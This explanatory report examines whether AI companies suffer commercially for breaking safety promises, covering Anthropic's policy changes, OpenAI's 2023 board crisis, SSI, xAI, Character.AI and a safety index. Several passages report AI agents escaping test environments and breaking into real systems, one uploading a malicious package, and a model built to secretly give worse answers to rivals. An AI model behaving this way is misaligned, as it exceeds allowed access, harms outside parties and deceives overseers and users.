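The people most attracted by a safety promise are also the most likely to notice when a company breaks it, because they read the policies and understand the tests. A company that never made such a promise would have fewer of these people to lose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that safety researchers were among Anthropic's closest allies for most of its history. By November 2026, some of the best known had publicly turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic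 "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

### How an outsider could spot safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a company as safer than its conduct justifies. A company can do this without lying, by publishing honest research on a minor danger while neglecting a major one, or by sincerely making a promise that it later finds too expensive to keep.

Specific promises are the easiest to check. SaferAI, which grades how AI developers manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced some numerical limits in its Responsible Scaling Policy with looser descriptions. It lowered the score again a year later, to 1.7, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's plans to go public. Anyone can do a simpler check by comparing a company's old and new policies to see whether requirements have become aims.

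Published details can also reveal a measure that serves the company more than the public. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its 319-page technical report described a safeguard that made the model secretly give worse answers when someone appeared to be using it to build a rival's advanced AI. Researchers found the passage within hours, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, though it kept the restriction. Anthropic may have seen this as a real safety measure, since it has long argued that it would be dangerous for less careful companies to lead, but the restriction also protected it from competitors.

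Silence from former staff is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because a contract may forbid them to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped this threat after it became public. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said in 2024 that it would not enforce them.

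Better evidence comes from what a company does when keeping a promise costs it money. Anthropic kept its promise when dealing with the Pentagon, though this concerned only how a customer could use Claude.

### OpenAI's departures in 2024

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team.

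Both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that he was right and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. By the end of the month, OpenAI had formed a new safety and security committee that included Altman.

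| Person | Role at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Independent work, then the AI Futures Project |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | May | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | May | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder | August | Anthropic, for about six months |
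| Miles Brundage | Adviser on readiness for advanced AI | October | Independent policy research |

Kokotajlo told Fortune in August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AI had left OpenAI. They did not all leave because of a broken promise. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November, which would have made it hard for him to stay in any case. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not why he was leaving.

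None of this visibly hurt OpenAI's business. A sale of staff shares valued the company at more than $80 billion in early 2024, and the October funding round valued it at $157 billion. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled to 200 million between November 2023 and August 2024. The business might have grown faster without the departures, but any effect was too small to see.

Anthropic's hiring of two prominent researchers, Leike and Schulman, is the clearest case of a rival benefiting from doubts about a company's safety promises. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in some measures of business sales the following year. But Menlo Ventures dated Anthropic's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about three weeks after Leike arrived and before Schulman did, so neither can have contributed much to that model.

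### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards Anthropic had to have ready before its models reached each one. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Anthropic replaced this system on February 24, 2026.

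| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause | No promise to pause alone |
| What rivals do | Keep Anthropic's own risk acceptable regardless | Follow the strictest standards only if confident that rivals do too |
| Future safeguards | Requirements at each level | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | No regular overall risk report | A risk report every three to six months, sometimes with outside review |

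Anthropic's original promise was weaker than many people remember. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran safeguards, but it reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. Even so, a critic of the company said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

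Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more powerful models on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard of protection against theft was "currently not possible".

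Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI largely accepted this. GovAI noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and thought an honest limit was better than a promise nobody would keep. But it warned that other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too.

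The timing counts against Anthropic. In the new policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, a careful company pausing while careless ones raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". It also said that its safeguards so far had come at a reasonable cost. It therefore withdrew the promise while it was still fairly easy to keep. In its defence, Anthropic announced the change publicly. A company that only wanted to look safe could have kept the old wording and quietly lowered its standards when a model failed a test.

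The new goals have had some effect. In April, Anthropic reported that it had completed an internal study of how keeping more customer data could improve its safeguards. Two months later it introduced the 30-day retention rule that put off banks and hospitals. The study probably influenced that rule, so a goal that Anthropic had called non-binding may have lost it sales. The company also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but not the power to stop Anthropic from training a model.

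### Who reacted to the change?

After Anthropic published its first safety policy, a prediction market opened on whether the company would ever pause under it. Bettors lowered the estimated chance in response to the weaker wording. It fell with each revision, from about a third to about 2% by June 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

Investors showed no such concern. Anthropic's valuation per dollar of revenue fell by about the same proportion in the funding round after the change as in the round before it.

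Customers' reaction is harder to judge, because the new policy took effect on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use. Four days later, Claude was the top free app in Apple's US store. Anthropic had become more popular than ever for keeping one safety promise, just after withdrawing another. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that markets reward safety when it is visible, as in a public fight with the Pentagon, but can't reward restraint in training a model. The week's events fit that argument, but publicity alone could also explain them, since few people had ever read the Responsible Scaling Policy.

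No wave of resignations followed the policy change. Safety researchers had publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic that month, but *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported their departures on February 16, eight days before the change. The best-known resignation from Anthropic came almost seven months after the change, when the company's shares were worth far more.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

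On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because of unsafe development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He warned that both companies were "gambling with our lives." He told Mills that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

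Mills reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. This makes his warning more believable, for the same reason that Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was believable. If he had only wanted attention, he could have waited to make money from the IPO before criticising the company.

The response from Coxon's former colleagues was more damaging than his resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Others had left AI labs with similar warnings, but this time important staff who were still at the company endorsed one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Investors could take that as a bad sign about the technology, but it is a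 better sign about Anthropic's honesty, since a company engaged in safety-washing would not normally let a senior scientist admit this publicly.

Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. He did not dispute that the technology was dangerous. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, found that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October, leading researchers were pressing for change from inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff who stay and argue can take up more of a company's time and management attention than staff who leave, though they may also make its products safer.

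In December, a second critic, Shaya Zarkesh, published a letter to his former colleagues at Anthropic. He had joined the company as an engineer in October 2024 and left about three months before publishing the letter. He was no longer sure that the world was better off because Anthropic existed, according to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. He still thought the founders had been sincere, but said that proposals that might make the company fall behind rarely won approval, while reasons to relax a safety rule were easy to find. Staff had once debated whether to work on more capable models at all, then aimed to keep up with rivals without speeding up the race. By the time he left, he said, many saw AI that improves itself as a goal worth pursuing.

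Two resignations are a tiny fraction of normal turnover. At the yearly rate implied by Zeki's data, about 166 of the people Anthropic employed at the end of 2025 would leave in 2026 for various reasons. Many could share Coxon's view without saying so, and retention figures would not show it.

### Break-ins during tests, and METR's review

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic faulted the models as well as the testers, because the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings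 were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

These incidents would have hurt Anthropic's reputation more if its rivals had avoided similar ones. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A customer who left Anthropic over the incidents would have struggled to find a leading supplier that had not had an incident of its own.

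In August Anthropic published a report concluding that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tentatively agreed in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would stop them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

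That last finding is the most relevant to safety-washing, because it describes a gap between what outsiders could see and what was true. But METR could find the gap only because Anthropic let it see the private material. The company had said in February that it aimed to have independent experts review its risk reports, and after METR's review Amodei promised more staff for monitoring and safeguards. METR's reasoning also implies that the risk will rise as models improve, since it is low only because they are weak. In a separate report in November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to the Associated Press.

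### The statement before the IPO

On November 18, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

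The signatories included safety researchers, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also people who want AI to develop faster. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. None of this makes the criticism wrong, and its two central facts are undisputed. Anthropic dropped the promise, and it uses AI to build better AI.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's general strategy, telling Nolan that it wanted to show a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to this vision. On the first day of trading, Amodei said the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure", NPR reported. The same day, Coxon spoke outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who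 wanted a ban on self-improving AI.

Investors seem to have ignored the statement, which contained little they did not already know. Anthropic had announced the policy change nine months earlier, and its S-1 described the danger at length.

### When a safety claim becomes a legal problem

Breaking a promise is not always illegal. US law on fraud and deceptive trade mostly concerns statements that were false or misleading when a company made them, so the wording matters a great deal.

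Courts usually reject legal claims based on vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, because a sensible buyer would not rely on such boasts. Amodei's remark that an "obsession with safety" was built into Anthropic's DNA is probably puffery. His promise to take as long as necessary to make models safe is more specific, but because it concerns the future, an investor alleging fraud would have to prove that he did not mean it when he said it. A statement about present facts, such as that a company runs a certain test before every release, is riskier because the company's own records can prove it false.

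Investors who sue over an ordinary public statement generally have to prove that it was false and important, that the company knew it was false or was reckless, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The rules for IPO documents are stricter, because buyers don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Suppose Anthropic's S-1 had contained an important false claim about safety, and the shares had fallen from the $83 offer price to $60 when the truth came out. Buyers could claim up to $23 for each of the 980 million shares, or about $22.5 billion in total, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. This liability helps explain why Anthropic warned in the S-1 that there could be "no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate.

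Regulators have punished false safety claims in other industries. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. The commission's early AI cases brought much smaller penalties. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of overstating how well its AI scanners detected weapons, and Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts.

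States have now brought similar claims against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman on June 1, 2026, under the state's ban on deceptive trade practices and other laws, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

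California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also alleged that OpenAI had told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had then refused to give details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

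California wants OpenAI to pay $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. The penalty would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, or $2.5 billion if the court counted each of a million misled users. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Both states still have to prove their allegations.

OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. How much each company disclosed may partly explain the different treatment, because Bonta's complaint is about secrecy as well as the break-in. If so, admitting a failure quickly could save a company money.

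California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than older consumer law. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about following it. Anthropic meets this requirement with its Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The Frontier Compliance Framework is therefore the first place to look for promises that a state could enforce.

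### Looking for a price

The commercial figures on either side of each event give no sign of a penalty, though something else was happening every time.

| Event | Before | After | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dissolves Superalignment, May 2024 | Valued at over $80 billion | $157 billion in October | Rapid growth in users |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | $27 per dollar of annual revenue | $21 in May | Ratio already falling; Pentagon dispute |
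| Coxon resigns, September 2026 | 43.8% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in August | 44.8% in October | Anthropic dropped its data retention rule |
| Center for AI Safety statement, November 2026 | $83 offer price | Just over $97 after one day | New shares often rise on their first day |

A modest penalty could easily go unnoticed in these numbers. If doubts about its promises had cost Anthropic 2% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the loss would have been about $340 million, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth in a year. Revenue would have grown 45% from the previous quarter instead of about 48%, and nobody outside the company could have identified the cause.

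Some losses would also take years to appear. A student who read Coxon's post may choose a different employer when she graduates, and a regulator who has stopped trusting a company may write stricter rules for it. Staff who have lost faith in the company may stay until they can sell more of their shares. NPR reported that employees other than the founders could sell no more than 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading.

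If breaking a promise really does a company so little harm, people will have less reason to believe the next promise, because a careless company could make it too. Anthropic's delay of its next model in November was more convincing than a new policy would have been, because the delay had already begun.

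## How have AI companies with different safety records fared?

Investors have paid high prices for AI companies with good, bad and unknown safety records, which suggests that they mostly ignore safety when deciding what a company is worth. Anthropic has the best grade in an independent safety index and grew fastest of four comparable companies, but adding one more company could erase that pattern. Elon Musk's xAI received a failing grade in the same index after reaching a valuation of $250 billion. Character.AI, which families sued over harm to teenagers, went bankrupt in October 2026, but its running costs alone were well above its highest revenue. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against a board set up to protect the company's mission, but the board never told them that safety was at stake, so they were not taking a position on safety.

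### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023. Its directors had to serve the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, even at investors' expense, and Microsoft had no seat despite committing about $13 billion. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three of the four, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work for OpenAI. The fourth, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, led the move, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article from a Chinese business site. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his post as board chair and resigned that evening.

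Microsoft learned of Altman's firing only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors, including the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed the board to bring him back, and some shareholders considered suing. The investors had no power to dismiss the directors, but they could hire the staff away. By Monday morning, Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI laboratory there, and it soon offered jobs to any colleagues who followed.

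More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The directors had meanwhile asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

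### Why the staff sided with Altman

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at risk. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the company's value at the start of the year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if Altman and most of the researchers left.

Employees also risked little by signing the letter. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, so even those who carried out their threat to leave would have kept a well-paid job with most of the same colleagues. The letter shows that employees preferred a company with Altman to one without him, but not how much they would have given up to keep him.

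Many employees were also loyal to Altman, who had raised the money for their research and led the company through the release of ChatGPT. But some of the apparent loyalty may have been fear. Toner said in 2024 that employees who had had bad experiences with Altman were afraid he would make their lives miserable if they opposed his return and he came back anyway. She had recently lost her board seat to Altman's supporters, so she had a motive to doubt their sincerity.

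The board's silence probably did the most to unite the staff. The directors never publicly gave an example of Altman's lack of candour. According to the employees' letter, they had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Even someone who cared deeply about safety would have wanted to know what danger justified that. Emmett Shear, the board's choice for interim chief executive, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

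The directors' reasons came out slowly. In March 2024 WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, blamed a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. If Toner is right, safety was part of the dispute, because a board cannot oversee safety without accurate information. But employees had not heard her account when they signed.

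Sutskever signed the letter and founded a company devoted to safety seven months later, which is a good reason not to read the letter as a rejection of safety. It is better evidence that a board's power is limited. The directors had complete legal control of OpenAI, but its value depended on employees who could leave together. The same could happen at Anthropic if its staff ever sided against the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

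### A company that sells only the promise of safety

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closest to offering investors a direct bet on safety. Sutskever started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. They said the company's only goal and only product would be a safe AI far more capable than people. They planned to release nothing before then, which they said would protect the company's research from short-term commercial pressure.

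Investors valued SSI at $5 billion that September, when it had ten employees. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. Its valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months, though it had no product or revenue. In July 2026 only 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). At the $32 billion valuation, that is nearly $1 billion per person.

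Sutskever's reputation can explain much of that price. He helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the modern AI boom, and led work on OpenAI's GPT models. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed SSI's valuation to his standing in the field. By comparison, Thinking Machines Lab, the company led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, before it had released a product and without making safety its sole purpose. Investors may have valued SSI $20 billion higher because of its focus on safety, but Sutskever is also a more celebrated scientist than Murati.

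SSI's promise to build only safe superintelligence is hard to check. The company gives up the income it could earn from ordinary products, but a careless founder who wanted to win the race might do the same to keep the team focused. By August 2026 SSI had published no research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), so outsiders could not compare its safety work with anyone else's. Sutskever had also begun to waver on the promise to release nothing until it had built superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now saw more value in letting people use powerful AI gradually.

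SSI's safety mission did not keep all three founders. Gross left in June 2025 and joined Meta, which had tried to buy the company. SSI still had no trouble raising money. On July 27, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). News reports put the investment at $5 billion. Nvidia had seen some of SSI's secret research before investing, so it may have known more about the company's safety work than other investors did. But it also had a commercial reason to invest, since SSI had mainly used Google's chips and would now use Nvidia's.

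SSI's current value is unclear. Neither company disclosed the price of the July deal, and reports at the time still quoted the $32 billion from April 2025. 智东西 cites PitchBook figures showing that SSI had raised $7 billion before the deal, although its two best-known rounds total only $3 billion. In late August, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of SSI's investors, wrote that he had tried a new model that would be the most important release of the year. Many people took this to mean SSI's first product, but he didn't name the company. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) was equally tentative.

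### xAI's scandals and its valuation

xAI is nearly the opposite case, because its safety record is poor and public. Musk founded it in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped to start. Investors valued it at $24 billion in May 2024. In March 2025 it merged with Musk's social network X in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business for $250 billion in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June.

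In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company for this. xAI apologised for the posts a few days later. Within a week of the Hitler posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's contract.

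A more serious scandal began at the end of 2025, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. On January 6, 2026, while the scandal was spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than it had sought. The reported valuation was about $230 billion.

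Most of those investors had probably agreed to buy before the worst of the news, so the round is weak evidence that they didn't care about it. The SpaceX deal came a month later, when the images were widely known, but Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so the price is a poor guide to what outsiders would have paid. Public investors bought SpaceX shares in June, but they were also buying a stake in its rocket and satellite businesses, so it is hard to tell whether xAI's record lowered the price.

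xAI did lose senior people. By February 2026 half of its 12 founders had left. Their reasons varied, but one of them, Igor Babuschkin, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support research on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, and it was popular with teenagers. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left for Google in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. A few days later, about 100 employees questioned their new chief executive about the company's future, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

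Megan Garcia filed the best-known lawsuit against Character.AI in October 2024, two months after the founders left. She sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after long conversations with its chatbots. The company tried to have the case dismissed on free-speech grounds, but the judge let it proceed, Futurism reported. Other families sued too. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for anyone under 18, and in January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

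Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). But the company said in its court filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

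The figures support that. They come from the chief executive's court declaration, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes secondhand from Koebler's reporting.

| Item | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Revenue in the company's best month ever | $5.3 million |
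| Shortfall with the best revenue and no legal costs | $4.2 million |

Even if Character.AI had earned as much every month as it did in its best month, it could not have covered its computing costs in 2026, let alone paid its staff. Its finances were worse in 2024, when it spent $13.8 million a month on computing. It later cut costs by adapting other companies' models instead of building its own.

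The lawsuits may still have determined when the company failed. Other AI companies survive years of losses because investors keep funding them, and few investors would want to fund a company facing an unknown number of claims over children's deaths. The ban on teenagers' chats may also have reduced revenue from subscriptions and advertising. Many employees quit because they doubted that the company would survive, but those doubts could have come from the lawsuits, the losses or the founders' departure.

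At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid just over $32 million for Character.ai's app, brand and models, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and a court still had to consider state regulators' objections. The two bids together equal about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation.

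Most of the investors who had bought in at that valuation avoided the loss. Part of Google's payment in 2024 went to buying out the company's investors, reportedly at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. They made roughly two and a half times their money before Garcia sued, so the lawsuits came too late to reduce their returns.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for existential risks, governance, and information sharing. They also sent each company 35 questions, and five responded.

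Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, judging it against a fixed standard rather than its rivals. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just says little about good ones, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Companies also get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute organised. However, the institute doesn't seem to favour its donors,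 as it gave Musk's company xAI a failing grade even though Musk had donated $10 million to it in 2015.

Anthropic received the highest safety grade, a C+, but the experts who graded the companies criticised it for weakening its promise to pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs too. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to deal with existential risks.

### Do better grades go with faster growth?

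The table compares the index with companies' valuations. Growth is a company's latest valuation as of March 2026 divided by the equivalent figure a year earlier.

| Company | Grade | Score | Recent valuation or market value | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | $1.9 trillion (November 2026) | 6.2 times |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | $852 billion (March 2026) | 2.8 times |
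| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Part of Alphabet | No separate figure |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | No separate figure for AI | No separate figure |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Not comparable |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Part of Alibaba | No separate figure |
| xAI, including X | F | 0.65 | $250 billion (February 2026) | 2.2 times |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
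| Mistral | F | 0.33 | €11.7 billion (September 2025) | 2.0 times |

Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba are worth a great deal, but mostly because of advertising and online shopping, so their share prices are a poor guide to what investors think of their AI safety. That leaves four companies with usable figures. A rank correlation measures whether the companies with better grades also grew faster:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

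Here n is the number of companies, and d is the difference between a company's rank for safety and its rank for growth. The result, ρ, is 1 if the two orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no relationship. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral rank in the same order for safety and growth, so every d is zero and ρ is 1.

Two rankings of four companies would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The perfect match here also depends on how we value xAI. If we compare the March 2025 valuation of $80 billion for xAI alone with the later $250 billion, its value grew to 3.1 times the earlier figure, which puts it ahead of OpenAI and lowers the rank correlation (ρ) from 1 to 0.8.

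SSI has a much larger effect. Its valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion over the same year, or 6.4 times, which slightly beats Anthropic. The index doesn't grade SSI. If the experts trusted its mission and put it first, ρ would stay at 1. If they put it last because it publishes almost nothing, which is more likely under the institute's method, the squared differences would add up to 20:

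ρ = 1 − 6 × 20 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0

Including one company with no product would eliminate the relationship. Z.ai could also weaken it. Its shares rose several-fold in the weeks after it went public, so it may have grown faster than Anthropic despite its D- grade. Adding Z.ai to the original four companies and ranking it first for growth lowers ρ to 0.7.

Even a reliable correlation between safety grades and valuations would not show that investors pay more for safer companies. Most of these valuations were set before the experts gave their grades, and Anthropic's valuation rose mainly because its sales grew. Successful companies can also afford outside tests and long reports, which can improve their grades.

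### When harm becomes expensive

Larger AI companies have faced lawsuits over harm to users without any visible damage to their value. Investors might still punish some companies for harm that ends in court, even if they ignore safety grades, as seems to have happened with Character.AI. The Future of Life Institute notes that families have also sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by people who then killed themselves. The first such suit against OpenAI came in August 2025, and seven months later investors valued the company at $852 billion.

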